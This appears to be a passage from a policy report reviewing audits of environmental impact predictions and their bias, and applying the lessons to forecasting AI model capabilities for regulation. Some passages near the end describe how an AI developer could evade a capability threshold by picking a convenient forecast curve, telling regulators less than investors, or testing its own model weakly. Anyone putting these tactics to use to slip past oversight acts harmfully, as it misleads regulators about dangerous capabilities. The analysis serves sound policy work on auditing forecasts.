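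The unaudited predictions were probably less accurate than the audited ones. Wood and colleagues list missing data, vague wording and dependence on time as the main reasons they could not audit a prediction. Long-range effects are generally harder to predict than immediate ones, and consultants may well write more vaguely when they are less sure. If so, the 79 percent figure overstates how accurate British consultants' predictions were overall.

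### A percentage that measures closeness

Ralf Buckley's 1991 Australian audit also produced a figure of 44 percent, but that figure measures something else. *Who's Assessing the Assessments?* (2000), an article in the trade magazine Canadian Consulting Engineer, reports that Buckley reviewed 181 statements. It gives the average accuracy as below 50 percent and says some predictions were wrong by a factor of more than 100. The article suggests that decision makers would have done better to flip a coin.

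Buckley's 44 percent measures how close predicted quantities came to measured ones, on average, not the share of predictions that were right. If closeness is the smaller value divided by the larger, a consultant who predicts 10 milligrams of a pollutant per liter scores 50 percent when the river contains 20, as does one who predicts 20 when it contains 10. The figure shouldn't be compared to a coin flip, which can only settle a question with two possible answers. Someone who guessed a pollutant's concentration at random could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand and would score close to zero.

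The average also doesn't show how many predictions were good enough to use. Ten predictions would average 44 percent if they all scored 44, or if five scored 88 and five scored zero. An official who would tolerate an error of up to a factor of two would reject all ten in the first case but accept five in the second.

Even so, regulators could use more measurements of this kind, because choosing a safety margin requires knowing how large the errors are. An auditor might mark a forecast that was 5 points too low and one that was 17 points too low both as inaccurate. *Post-development Auditing of EIA Predictive Techniques* (Wood, 1999) measured the size of errors in environmental predictions by analyzing the remaining error between predicted and actual impacts at a site. The hundredfold errors in Australia are a reason to look at the spread of errors as well as the average, since one very large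 error could do more damage than many small ones.

### Who collected the data

University scientists monitoring a power station in Wisconsin designed their measurements for an audit and began taking them before the plant was finished. Culhane considers this a model audit, but it covered only one project. To cover 29 projects at moderate cost, he had to rely on other people's records, which varied in quality. He had adequate numerical data for only 53 percent of the 239 impacts. For 69 impacts he relied on interviews or documents, which are adequate for checking a prediction about stray bullets but less so for one about water quality.

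The agencies had kept far more figures on economic effects than on wildlife, and the teams found numerical data for only nine biological impacts. The audit is therefore weakest on the kind of harm that NEPA's supporters most wanted to prevent. Culhane criticized the agencies for these gaps in their records, because an agency that doesn't know what effects its projects had can't improve its next predictions.

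In Britain, local experts supplied most of the Aberdeen team's verdicts, using either monitoring results or their own judgment of events. The team sought second opinions on verdicts based on judgment. It could audit about half the predictions at Sullom Voe and Cow Green, the two projects with the most intensive monitoring, but only 4 percent at Flotta and 10 percent at Redcar. The consultants at Redcar had predicted the air pollution from the steelworks alone, but the monitors were placed where it could not be separated from pollution from other sources.

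*Environmental auditing* (Bailey, Hobbs and Saunders, 1992) examined the predictions for a range of artificial waterways in Western Australia. It called the level of accuracy encouraging, but many of the predictions could not be followed up because monitoring data were missing.

Cow Green never had a formal environmental assessment, so the Aberdeen team took most of the project's predictions from transcripts of parliamentary committee hearings in the 1960s. Of the 27 predictions on which the team reached a verdict, 14 were accurate, compared with 30 of 50 for the three projects with impact statements. The numbers are small, and the team concluded that the formal statements had done no better. It also saw no sign that predictions had improved in the ten years between Cow Green and Sullom Voe.

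The table compares the audits. The last column counts every prediction without a verdict as wrong, so it gives a minimum.

| Audit | Material | Cases with a verdict | Main result | Accurate, as a share of all predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culhane | 29 US statements, 1,105 forecasts | 239 selected impacts | 27% close, 27% within a vague range, 6% inconsistent | Not comparable; the team chose which to check |
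| Clark, Bisset and Tomlinson | 4 UK projects, 791 predictions | 77 | 57% accurate | 6% |
| Buckley | 181 Australian statements | Not comparable | Predicted and measured values 44% close on average | Not comparable |
| Bailey and colleagues | Artificial waterways in Western Australia | Many lacked data | Accuracy "encouraging" | Not comparable |
| Morrison-Saunders (1996), in *EIA auditing to determine environmental management performance* | 6 Western Australian projects, 340 predictions | 75 impacts that occurred | 57% predicted accurately, 29% inaccurately, 14% unexpected | Not comparable; starts from impacts |
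| Wood and colleagues | 28 UK projects, 865 predictions | 488 | 79% accurate or nearly so | 44% |

### Effects that nobody predicted

Consultants were much better at identifying a project's effects than at predicting their size. Wood and colleagues found only six unpredicted impacts across 28 projects. Culhane's interviewees could name three unpredicted impacts across 29 projects, two of them minor and beneficial. The third was harmful, as dredging in Tacoma Harbor stirred up material that scientists recognized as toxic only after the impact statement was published. EIANZ likewise reports that assessors rarely miss an impact, although they often overestimate or underestimate its size.

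Two of Culhane's findings make this record less impressive. He counted 188 types of impact in the 29 statements he studied, from noise to age discrimination, and writers who list that many impacts are unlikely to miss much. He also found five impacts that the writers had understated so badly that he didn't consider them properly anticipated. One of the five was an impact that a reviewer from the Environmental Protection Agency had correctly predicted and the Corps had flatly denied.

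The Aberdeen team found more omissions. Most were indirect effects some distance away, such as the quarrying of stone for construction, but the writers also left out a few direct effects. They often listed the separate factors without noticing how these would combine. The team thought a simple grid would have helped, with the project's activities along one side and environmental features along the other, because somebody would have had to consider each pair.

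Morrison-Saunders gets a higher rate because he starts with actual impacts instead of predictions. He recorded 75 impacts that had occurred at six projects, then looked for each in the earlier documents. Assessors had failed to expect 14 percent of them, or about ten. His method is probably the better test for surprises, because auditors who begin with a list of predictions can easily overlook an effect that was never on it. It also suits AI models, since a developer could list the dangerous abilities that testers discover in a finished model and check how many its forecast had covered.

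### Does the overall rate matter?

Some of the auditors came to doubt that accuracy was worth measuring. Morrison-Saunders reports that Bailey and colleagues learned little from their accuracy figures about what had happened to the environment. A consultant who correctly predicts that nothing will happen raises the accuracy rate but provides little information. Morrison-Saunders adds that an impact statement would still score well if it were right about several minor, reversible effects and wrong about one serious, permanent effect.

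A prediction of harm can also fail to come true because people act on it. Of the 340 predictions in Western Australia, 150 had no corresponding impact, and in about a third of those cases someone had taken steps that avoided it. A strict auditor might unfairly mark such a prediction wrong. The same would happen to a developer that forecast dangerous knowledge of biology and then removed the relevant texts from its training data, unless the auditor knew about the change.

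Wrong predictions sometimes did little harm because managers noticed the problems and fixed them. The builders of one small dam predicted that lampreys, eel-like fish that swim upstream to spawn, would get past the wall by traveling overland, but the shape of the wall stopped them. The managers saw this, smoothed the corners, filled the cracks and laid mesh to guide the fish. Later monitoring showed that the lampreys were getting through. Of the 31 impacts that needed a response at Morrison-Saunders's six projects, 28 got one. The assessors had predicted 18 of those 28 impacts wrongly or not at all.

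Morrison-Saunders concludes that auditors should focus on how well managers handle a project's effects. That makes sense when managers can fix a mistake after they notice it, as they could at the dam. It is less reassuring if someone steals the weights of a model whose capabilities were underestimated.

The objection does show why an overall accuracy rate is a poor guide to whether a rule can depend on a forecast. A developer that correctly predicted 19 scores on ordinary tests but got the one for biological weapons wrong would be 95 percent accurate and still let a dangerous training run through. In the American audit, the controversial forecasts were the least accurate. They averaged 2.29 on Culhane's four-rank scale, where 4 is the best, compared with 2.80 for all forecasts, and none was rated "close".

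## Whether environmental predictions understate harm, and why

An accuracy rate doesn't show which way the wrong forecasts missed. Suppose ten consultants, each studying a different river, all predict 10 milligrams of a pollutant per liter of water. If five rivers contain 8 milligrams and five contain 12, the errors are random. If all ten contain 12, the consultants are biased, although the typical miss is still 2 milligrams. A regulator who knew about the bias could add 2 milligrams to the next forecast. That wouldn't correct random errors, which call for a safety margin.

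Critics of impact statements often accuse the people who write them of optimism bias. The evidence strongly supports this accusation for some kinds of prediction, but is weak or contradicts it for others.

### Mines that broke the water standards

The claim that environmental predictions understate harm has the most support at American metal mines. Many ores contain sulfides, which can form acid when miners expose them to air and water. The acid dissolves metals and carries them into streams and groundwater. Kuipers, Maest and colleagues (2006), in *Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mines*, checked the predictions for 25 mines against later measurements.

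The researchers do not total the mines that were expected to meet water standards, but in their mine-by-mine listings, 22 of the 25 had at least one statement predicting a low impact, which they take to mean staying within the standards. Two mines had no usable prediction, and the statement for the McLaughlin Mine in California predicted trouble. Mining then caused breaches at 19 of the 25 mines, including 16 (73 percent) of the 22 with a low-impact prediction. Groundwater also exceeded the standards at two of the remaining six, but the cause may have been natural.

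Earthworks, a nonprofit that campaigns against destructive mining, funded the study with support from the Wilburforce Foundation. The choice of mines may be a bigger source of bias than the funding. The researchers needed mines with accessible data, and mines with known pollution tend to have more data. They deliberately included some mines without notable problems, but 73 percent may still be too high for mines in general. It could also be too low, because acid can take decades to appear and some of the clean mines may still pollute.

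Most of the statements made one prediction that ignored the company's planned mitigation and another that assumed it would work. Of the 15 mines that broke surface water standards, four were predicted to have a low impact without mitigation, and 11 with it. Looking only at polluted mines favors the gloomier prediction, but the predictions without mitigation also did somewhat better across all the mines with enough information. They were right at 12 of 18 mines, compared with 10 of 20 for the predictions with mitigation, if a "moderate" or "high" rating counts as predicting a breach and each mine's most pessimistic statement is used.

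Mitigation failed at 16 mines, and at one of them it failed in two ways. At nine, liners leaked, embankments failed or waste spilled. At four, mixing or separating the acid-forming rock did not have the intended effect, and at three the precautions were inadequate or missing. One company sprayed leftover processing solution on land, where it damaged the vegetation and contaminated the water with cyanide. No company had tested in the field or the laboratory how much its precautions would improve the water. The statement for Thompson Creek in Idaho justified the mine's rock-handling techniques as "demonstrated by their use throughout the mining industry".

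Other mistakes came earlier. At Golden Sunlight in Montana, a test showed that the ore could produce acid. The assessors dismissed the result, partly because old mine workings on the site hadn't produced acid, but the new waste dumps did. At Zortman and Landusky, also in Montana, the engineers designed for a storm expected once in 100 years, but at least four larger storms hit within 25 years.

### Emissions from Australian fossil fuel projects

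The Australian Conservation Foundation's *Emissions exposé* (2022) compared the direct greenhouse gas emissions of 48 coal, oil and gas facilities with the estimates their owners gave when seeking approval. The foundation is an environmental campaign group and worked with undergraduates at the Australian National University. About a third of the facilities emitted more than estimated. Eleven exceeded their estimates by more than the team could attribute to ordinary variation or changes in accounting.

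A change in accounting can make an accurate estimate look wrong. Regulators convert methane into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide, and raised the conversion factor from 21 to 25 during the period. A mine that leaked exactly as much methane as its consultants predicted would therefore have reported 19 percent more carbon dioxide equivalent than they predicted.

The largest excess, 16 million tonnes, came from the Gorgon gas project of Chevron, which had counted on burying much of the project's carbon dioxide underground. The burial system started late and then buried less than planned. But in the three years before it was running, the project's emissions also exceeded Chevron's estimate for operating without burial, by 15, 35 and 34 percent. The team attributes most of the first year's excess to the methane factor and can't explain the excess in the other two years. Chevron disputed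 the research and said the study's assumptions appeared to be incorrect, according to The Conversation.

At least another third of the projects emitted over 25 percent less than estimated, since two in three missed by more than 25 percent and only one in three emitted more than estimated. Most of these had closed or were running below capacity, and the team found none that had emitted less because it installed cleaner technology. The count of projects therefore shows no tendency to understate harm, but it is a poor test of the consultants' accuracy, because a mine that closes early emits less no matter how badly they misjudged the methane in each tonne of coal.

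The sample probably contains too many high emitters as well. Companies had to report a facility's emissions only if they exceeded 100,000 tonnes in a year. Origin Energy expected its gas pipeline to emit about 5,000 tonnes a year after construction. The pipeline entered the data because it emitted 100,274 tonnes, about 20 times the estimate. A facility that was expected to emit 120,000 tonnes but emitted 80,000 could have gone unrecorded.

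### Jobs and taxes from coal mines

Companies that want approval also predict benefits. *Years late and millions short* (Collard, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) audited three coal mines in endangered caribou habitat in British Columbia. The mines delivered 59 percent of the forecast employment and 34 percent of the forecast corporate tax. *Environmental Impact Assessments not living up to promise, says study* (Tumbler RidgeLines, 2023) gives the employment figures as 12,245 person-years forecast between 1999 and 2019 and 7,260 delivered.

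The head of the province's mining association objected that companies had left coal in the ground when prices fell and mined it after the study ended, creating "hundreds of millions of dollars" in economic activity (CTV News, *B.C. coal mines' economic impact overstated, thwarting environmental analysis*). An interviewee in Tumbler RidgeLines said the mines and their supporting industry now employed about 1,100 people. Some of the missing benefits evidently came after the study ended. The objection also reveals a weakness in the sample. The three mines are neighbors and were hit by the same fall in coal prices, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

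Overestimating production would explain why projects created fewer jobs than predicted, but it can't explain why some Australian projects emitted more than predicted. A company that expects to mine more coal than it does should overestimate its emissions too.

### Audits that found no general lean

Culhane's American audit, reported in *Decision Making by Voluminous Speculation*, covered many more kinds of project. It found 25 impacts smaller than forecast and 10 larger. If the impacts were independent and equally likely to be smaller or larger than forecast, a split at least that uneven would occur only about one time in 60. Some impacts belonged to the same project, though, so they may not have been independent. On its face, the audit suggests that the forecasters exaggerated the impacts.

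The 35 impacts include benefits as well as harms, though, and 25 of them were economic or social. Of the ten physical and biological impacts, eight were smaller than forecast and two were larger. Culhane separately lists four harmful physical or biological impacts that the writers had missed or badly understated. Adding these four to the two larger impacts gives eight against six, which is close to even.

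The economic forecasts in Culhane's study were the least accurate of the four types, averaging 2.51 on his four-rank scale, compared with 2.80 overall. In 11 cases, the forecast predicted an economic effect but the data showed no clear sign of one. Culhane thinks this may fit the "cynical conventional wisdom" about inflated justifications for projects, but he notes that the difference is small compared with the spread of the ratings.

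Agencies sometimes forecast a ceiling instead of their best guess, which also makes the actual harm fall below the forecast. When the Army Corps of Engineers blasted rock near Boston, it promised to keep vibration at the nearest building at or below 0.5 inches per second. Only three readings in 36 days of blasting exceeded 0.23. An auditor who mistook the ceiling for a best guess would call the Corps pessimistic. The same confusion could arise over a capability forecast if a developer didn't say whether its number was a ceiling or a best guess.

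Agencies also mostly took the harm-reducing measures they had promised. Besides the mitigation promises he audited directly, Culhane recorded 15 cases in which mitigation was carried out and one in which it was not. This is consistent with the failures at the mines, where companies generally installed the liners, which then leaked.

In Buckley's Australian audit, predictions that understated the impact were 33 percent close to the measured values on average, and the rest were 53 percent close. This shows that the understatements were worse, not that they were more common. The overall average of 44 percent allows a rough estimate of how common they were. If *s* is the share of predictions that understated the impact:

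33*s* + 53(1 − *s*) = 44, so *s* = 0.45

Slightly under half of the predictions understated the impact. But an underestimate that scores 33 percent means the actual impact was three times the prediction, while an overestimate that scores 53 percent is wrong by a factor of less than two. A regulator concerned about harm would want a margin large enough to cover the larger errors.

| Audit | Worse than forecast | Better than forecast | Lean |
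|---|---|---|---|
| Kuipers and colleagues, mine water | 16 of 22 mines predicted to meet standards | None possible among those 22 | Strongly toward understated harm |
| Australian Conservation Foundation, emissions | About 1 in 3 projects | At least 1 in 3, by more than 25% | None by count; 11 large unexplained excesses |
| Collard and colleagues, coal mine benefits | Jobs at 59% of forecast, tax at 34% | None | Toward overstated benefit |
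| Culhane, physical and biological impacts | 6 larger, missed or badly understated | 8 smaller | None clear |
| Buckley, measured impacts | About 45% of predictions | About 55%, including any exactly right | None by count; understatements were larger |

Environmental impact statements as a whole don't reliably understate harm. They tend to understate it most clearly where approval depended on a favorable prediction, as it did for the mines.

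### Lying, over-confidence or selection

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large projects, made the best-known argument that promoters deliberately misstate their forecasts. In 2002 he and two colleagues compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Almost nine in ten cost more than estimated, and the average overrun was 28 percent overall and 45 percent for rail. Estimates had not improved in 70 years. Flyvbjerg argued that honest mistakes would have included overestimates as well as underestimates and would have shrunk with experience. He concluded that promoters were misrepresenting costs to get their projects approved.

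Forecasters learn from experience only if they find out how their forecasts turned out. In *Accountability and Transparency in British Columbia's Mining Sector*, Al Bouchi, Collard and Dempsey (2025) report that no government agency there systematically checks whether mines deliver the promised benefits. Without such checks, honest forecasters could stay over-confident for decades. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described how people plan from the details of the case at hand and neglect how similar cases ended. The engineers at Zortman and Landusky may simply have been too sure of their storm estimate.

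Lying is easier to detect when someone gives different figures to different audiences. MACH Energy told the government of New South Wales that emissions from an expanded Mount Pleasant coal mine would peak at 607,000 tonnes in 2041, when the mine would be producing about twice as much coal as in 2020. But it asked the national emissions regulator for an annual limit of more than 660,000 tonnes starting in 2021. A low forecast helps a company win approval, while a high limit helps it avoid paying for excess emissions. A regulator should therefore ask to see both figures, although a gap between them doesn't prove dishonesty, since anyone asking for a limit wants some room beneath it.

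Bias can also arise when every forecaster is honest and neutral. Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau showed in 2013 that choosing projects for their favorable forecasts is enough to cause it. Suppose 80 of 100 proposed mines would pollute, and a test is wrong for one in five of both the polluting and the clean mines. The test passes 16 of the 80 polluting mines and 16 of the 20 clean ones. If the authority approves only mines that pass, half of the approved mines will pollute. An auditor who visits them will find 16 predictions that understated pollution and none that overstated it.

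Something like this must have happened with the American mines. Kuipers and colleagues point out that, with a few exceptions, an agency couldn't approve a mine unless the environmental impact statement predicted acceptable water quality after mitigation. Nearly every mine that opened therefore had a favorable prediction, which could be wrong only if the water turned out to be unacceptable. Selection doesn't easily explain the gap between the predictions with and without mitigation, because both came from the same approved mines. The gap suggests that forecasters trusted mitigation measures without testing them, although a company that wanted a favorable prediction would also find it convenient to be optimistic about mitigation.

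The McLaughlin Mine's statement correctly predicted harm to its water. The mine also had an exclusion that protected it from state enforcement over groundwater, which may have made a candid forecast less risky. One mine isn't much evidence, but legislators could test the idea by comparing forecasts made under rules that attach different consequences to them.

Predictions may also understate harm because the applicant pays the consultant who prepares them. Earthworks' *New scientific research reveals widespread failure* says the groups that released the mine study recommended preventing conflicts of interest between mining companies and the experts who prepare their predictions. A good test would compare company-hired and regulator-hired consultants on the same projects, but none of these audits did that. The statements Culhane studied came from federal agencies, but an agency such as the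 Corps was often promoting its own project, so his results don't settle whether independence helps.

### Correcting a forecast with the record of earlier ones

A regulator can correct a bias without knowing its cause by using reference class forecasting, which Flyvbjerg developed from Kahneman and Tversky's work. The forecaster measures how far similar finished projects missed their estimates, then uses the distribution of those errors to adjust the new estimate.

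In 2004 Flyvbjerg and the consulting firm COWI prepared such adjustments for Britain's Department for Transport. Half of the past road projects in their data had overrun by more than 15 percent, and one in five by more than 32 percent. For a road that its planners expect to cost £200 million:

- An even chance of staying within budget requires 200 × 1.15 = £230 million.
- An 80 percent chance requires 200 × 1.32 = £264 million.

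The first £30 million corrects the bias. The other £34 million is a safety margin against random error, and its size depends on how much risk the department will accept. The British Treasury has also published standard uplifts for officials to use when they lack better evidence. These go up to 44 percent for standard civil engineering and 200 percent for equipment and development projects. Officials can reduce them as they bring a project's risks under control.

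The same approach works for a yes-or-no prediction. The American study included 13 mines that were close to surface water, or discharged into it, and had rock with a moderate or high potential to release acid or other contaminants. Eleven of them broke surface water standards, including ten that were predicted in their statements to meet them. An agency considering a fourteenth such mine should start by assuming about an 11 in 13 chance that it will break the standards, and ask the company for evidence that its precautions will work better than those at the other mines.

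Uplifts are less reliable if the original forecasters were lying, because a promoter who knows that officials will add 15 percent can take 15 percent off first. The method also needs a fair number of comparable cases. A regulator with a developer's last five capability forecasts could roughly estimate the average error but would learn almost nothing about the worst error in twenty. If training methods changed between models, even the average would be doubtful.

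### What a developer gains from a wrong forecast

A low forecast of a model's hacking ability is optimistic from a regulator's point of view because it predicts less danger, but it may disappoint investors. A developer that faces a capability threshold therefore has a reason to give its regulator a lower forecast of the next model's capabilities than it gives its investors.

Suppose a rule applies to any training run with a central forecast of 50 percent or more on a hacking test, and the developer's staff expect 52. The developer can avoid the rule by filing a forecast of 48, possibly without lying. Several curves often fit the results of small trial runs about equally well, and the developer can choose the one that gives 48. It can also base the forecast on a modest plan for post-training, then do more after the main run. Mining companies were similarly free to assume that a liner would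 hold. The temptation to file a low forecast would be stronger if the regulator could refuse the run than if it could only order extra tests.

A developer with a reason to understate capabilities to a regulator has the opposite incentive with investors, whom it must persuade that an expensive training run will be worth it. A regulator could ask for the projections that the company gave its board and investors and compare them with the forecast it filed. This comparison would be more useful for checking forecasts about hacking than about biology, because investors mostly want to hear about programming and office work. A developer could sincerely promise them a model that programs very well but knows little about biological viruses, but it would have more trouble explaining why that model would be poor at hacking.

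Penalties can also bias forecasts. If a legislature fined developers for under-forecasts and ignored over-forecasts, a cautious company would forecast high capabilities for every run, and the regulator could no longer use the forecasts to tell dangerous runs from harmless ones. Perjury under SB 1047 would have been hard to prove against someone who picked the most convenient of several defensible forecast curves.

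An AI developer may also control the evidence used to check its forecast. Anyone with access to a river can sample the water below a mine, but the developer often runs the tests on its own finished model. If it forecast a score of 48, it has a reason not to try very hard to elicit the model's full capability. If the model then scores 49, an auditor who relied on that score would record the forecast as accurate, even if a determined tester could have got 65.

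Honest forecasting wouldn't entirely solve the problem, because a rule that exempts models with low forecasts would exempt some whose forecasts were too low by chance. Of two equally capable models, the one whose developer happened to guess low is more likely to escape scrutiny. An auditor who later checked only the exempted runs would find a disproportionate number of under-forecasts and might suspect cheating. Checking runs on both sides of the threshold would show whether the developers' forecasts were biased.

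## What environmental predictions did to approvals

A prediction of environmental harm can prevent that harm only if somebody acts on it. Officials may ignore it and approve the project anyway. They may also act on a wrong prediction, refusing a harmless project or approving a damaging one. Researchers can rarely tell how well officials chose, because nobody can measure the effects of a project that was never built.

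### Wind farms near Gibraltar

The most direct test comes from Tarifa in southern Spain, where companies wanted to build wind farms at 53 sites. Thousands of storks, kites and other soaring birds migrate through the area across the Strait of Gibraltar, and turbine blades kill birds. *Weak relationship between risk assessment studies and recorded mortality in wind farms* (Ferrer, de Lucas et al., 2012) compared the bird deaths that followed with the bird surveys officials had used to choose among the sites.

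In 1999 and 2000, observers with binoculars watched each site for 107 to 228 hours, spread over a year. They noted each bird's species and whether it flew below, level with or above the planned blades, and they counted 291,278 birds. One risk index combined these counts with the share of species that were endangered or prone to collisions. Another combined the number of nests nearby with their distance. Planning officials used the indexes and their own judgment to sort the sites into three levels of risk, then approved 20 and refused 33.

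The surveys clearly influenced approvals. Observers had seen an average of 22.5 birds an hour at blade height over the refused sites and 11.5 over the approved ones. The approved sites scored significantly lower on all ten risk measures compared.

The 20 farms, with 252 turbines, started up between 2005 and 2008. Trained observers searched under every turbine every day and found 596 dead birds, including 138 griffon vultures. That came to 1.33 deaths per turbine per year, one of the highest rates recorded. Some farms killed far more birds than others, but the surveys had not predicted which ones. The number of birds seen per hour explained only 0.04 percent of the variation in deaths, and farms at the higher risk level killed no more birds than those at the lowest. The surveys did slightly better for single species. Sites with more vultures tended to have more vulture deaths, but the relationship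 explained only 14 percent of the variation and fell just short of statistical significance.

Officials had approved only the sites with low or medium risk, so the study could compare those sites only with one another. Counts of birds at blade height varied about a quarter as much among the approved sites as among the refused ones. Such a narrow range can hide a relationship that would appear across all the proposed sites, just as exam scores may barely predict grades at a university that admits only top scorers. With only 20 farms, a correlation also has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate relationship.

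Ferrer and colleagues raise this problem and give several replies. Among the approved sites, deaths did not rise with the total number of birds. For vultures and kestrels, the counts at approved and refused sites overlapped so much that they think they had enough data. They also argue that if the aim was to license only low-impact farms, such high death rates show that the method failed.

These replies don't establish that the refused sites would have been equally safe. Tarifa is on a major migration route, so even its safest sites might be dangerous by the standards of other places. By the researchers' own estimate, the refused site with the most vultures would have between 0 and 3.4 vulture deaths per turbine per year, compared with 0 to 1.46 where observers saw the fewest. The ranges overlap, but the upper limit is more than twice as high, so refusing the busiest sites may have saved some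 vultures.

The researchers think the surveys failed because the assessors assumed that deaths would rise in proportion to the number of birds. Soaring birds follow wind currents, which depend on the terrain, so a badly placed turbine can kill many birds even at a site where few fly. Vulture deaths varied almost three times as much between turbines on the same farm as between farms. But the observers had surveyed whole sites, before anyone had decided where the turbines would go. A forecast of an AI model's average score across many tests could fail similarly if the danger came from one ability.

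### How often authorities refuse

The officials at Tarifa refused 62 percent of the sites, which is exceptional. The Australian National Audit Office's *Referrals, Assessments and Approvals of Controlled Actions* (2020) gives official figures for Australia's main environmental law from its start in July 2000 to June 2019. Companies and others referred 6,253 proposals to the environment minister. The minister or a delegate rejected 10 at once as clearly unacceptable and decided that 4,038 needed no approval. Of the proposals that went through assessment to a final decision, the government approved 1,050 and refused 11:

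11 ÷ 1,061 = 1.0 percent

The rejection rate has stayed low. Campbell (2025), a critic of the system, counts 226 approvals and two rejections under the government that took office in 2022. The rejected projects were a solar farm and a coal mine.

Other countries also refuse few projects. *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally* (Singh, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 68 statements from British Columbia, California, the Mexican state of Veracruz, Brazil, England and Wales, Queensland and New Zealand. Authorities had approved 78 percent of the projects, rejected 4 percent and were still considering the rest. *The interminable issue of effectiveness* (Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues, 2004) cites an older survey of 14 jurisdictions, in which six reported no rejections and eight reported rejecting between 1 and 20 percent of projects.

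| Projects | Final decisions | Refused | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarifa wind farms (Ferrer and colleagues) | 53 | 33 | 62% |
| Australia, 2000 to mid-2019 (Australian National Audit Office) | 1,061 | 11 | 1% |
| Australia, 2022 to 2025 (Campbell) | 228 | 2 | 1% |
| Seven jurisdictions, mostly 2012 to 2015 (Singh and colleagues) | about 56 | about 3 | about 5% |

Predictions may have an effect even when the refusal rate is low, because a company may give up before a decision. Another 785 Australian proposals that needed approval had no final decision by June 2019. Some were still being assessed, but others had lapsed or been withdrawn. Cashmore and colleagues also cite evidence that a working assessment system deters companies from proposing the most damaging projects, although proposals that were never made are hard to count.

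Assessment can also stop a project through delay, even if the assessors expect little harm, because the company may run out of money while it waits. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer looked at 89 renewable energy projects in three Australian states that had entered the federal process since 2023 and needed approval. Only one had received a final decision.

Australia has since given predictions more power to block projects. According to the law firm Ashurst, the Senate passed a package of reforms on November 27, 2025. The law now defines "unacceptable impacts" for each thing it protects, such as a threatened species. Hall & Wilcox's *EPBC Act reform* explains that the minister can't approve a project with such an impact, and the company can't make up for it with environmental work elsewhere. The Parliamentary Library's *Environment Protection Reform Bill 2025* (2025) describes an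 exception in the bill as introduced, under which the minister could approve such a project in the national interest. Apart from that exception, a prediction can now decide whether a project goes ahead, so errors about impacts close to the unacceptable threshold will matter more than they did when the minister could weigh the harm against other considerations.

### Who decides that an impact is significant

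Refusal rates are low partly because assessors rarely conclude that a project will do serious harm. The typical statement that Singh and colleagues reviewed listed only two significant impacts. This might be because early screening had already removed the worst projects, but the researchers also found weaknesses in how assessors decided which impacts were significant.

In every statement, assessors relied on professional judgment for most or all of these decisions. Almost half of the statements used a numerical threshold for some impacts, often without explaining the choice, and 69 percent did not clearly describe their criteria. The people affected helped to decide only in New Zealand, where Maori teams assessed the effects on their own cultural values.

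About a fifth of the statements rated impacts both before and after the company's planned mitigation. The assessors planned mitigation for 447 significant impacts and judged that 425 of them would no longer be significant afterward. None of the 68 statements documented both how well the mitigation would work and how uncertain that was. Some promises were vague, with phrases such as "where feasible" or "will attempt".

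A short forecast period could also make an impact look smaller. Most of the nine statements for mines at risk of acid drainage covered no more than four years after closure, although the acid can flow for decades or centuries.

The assessors first called these impacts significant, then concluded that 95 percent of them would not be after mitigation. Screening can't explain that change. The mitigation measures may have been good, but the American mines that broke water standards after similar assurances give reason to doubt it. An AI developer could likewise forecast strong hacking ability accurately and then decide that its safeguards made the risk acceptable. If a rule left both judgments to the developer, even accurate forecasts might stop very few training runs.

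### Changes short of refusal

Assessment more often changes how a company builds a project than whether it builds it. According to Cashmore and colleagues, several British studies found design changes in about half to two-thirds of cases, and a Dutch study of 100 projects found them in 52 percent. Most changes were fine-tuning, and assessors seldom persuaded a company to choose a different site. In one British study, half the projects changed after companies had published their assessments, and these late changes could make some of the proposed mitigation obsolete.

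Estimates of how much environmental assessments affect final decisions depend heavily on how researchers measure the effect. In a study of 40 British decisions by Wood and Jones, 35 percent of planning officers said the assessment had a substantial or considerable influence on their recommendation, but only one officer, or 3 percent, thought the decision would have gone the other way without it. Another 47 percent said it had made no difference, and 50 percent said the decision would have been the same but the assessment had helped in other ways, such as in setting conditions. A Dutch review of ten assessments found a similar gap: project documents showed an effect in two cases, while the people involved perceived an effect in six.

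Conditions on approval may be the most common result of environmental assessments. In an international survey of 324 people who worked with assessments, 72 percent said assessments were very or moderately influential in setting conditions. More than half of the respondents belonged to the profession's international association, and people tend to believe in their own work. Emmelin, a critic, asked "what else would one expect an emerging profession to state?" when researchers concluded that assessment was doing good and needed more resources.

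In Australia, 1,034 of the 1,050 approvals (98 percent) carried conditions. The Australian National Audit Office found that 79 percent of the approvals it sampled had conditions that did not follow the department's own guidance or contained clerical or administrative errors. These flaws made it harder for officials to monitor the conditions or achieve their intended results. Even a good prediction does little to protect a threatened species when the resulting condition is too badly written to enforce.

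Few of these studies measured the environment afterward, so they mostly show that projects changed, not that the changes helped. Cashmore and colleagues conclude that assessment's contribution to sustainable development is largely unknown, but suspect it is larger than people usually assume.

### Procedure without a required outcome

American law doesn't require an agency to change its decision because of predicted environmental harm. The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), about a Forest Service permit for a ski resort. According to the Environmental Law Reporter, the impact statement mostly recommended general steps for reducing harm outside the resort. The Court held that this was enough, because an agency has to discuss mitigation reasonably fully but can act without a complete plan. According to LexPlug's summary of the case, the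 National Environmental Policy Act aims to prevent "uninformed, rather than unwise, agency action".

The Court also ruled that the agency didn't have to analyze the worst case. It deferred to the White House's Council on Environmental Quality, which had replaced a rule requiring worst-case analysis with a more flexible one that called for credible scientific evidence. A similar rule for AI might let a developer report its expected score and leave out the one-in-twenty outcome that would worry a regulator most.

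For decades, though, opponents could delay a project by persuading a court that its statement was incomplete. According to a Cato Institute essay, lower courts had turned the law into "a powerful tool to defeat major infrastructure projects", even though the Supreme Court had never ruled for a NEPA challenger. Agencies responded by writing encyclopedic statements that could survive a lawsuit. The threat of a lawsuit gave them a reason to cover every topic, but not to make accurate predictions.

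The Supreme Court weakened this threat in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* on May 29, 2025. The Surface Transportation Board, a federal agency, had authorized an 88-mile railway in Utah's Uinta Basin. An appeals court ruled that the board should have said more about the effects of other projects at either end of the line, such as new oil wells. The federal government sided with the railway's backers (Kranz and Perls, 2025), and the justices ruled for them 8-0. They held that courts owe agencies substantial deference and that the board didn't have to consider projects separate in time and place from the railway (Environmental Law Reporter, 2025).

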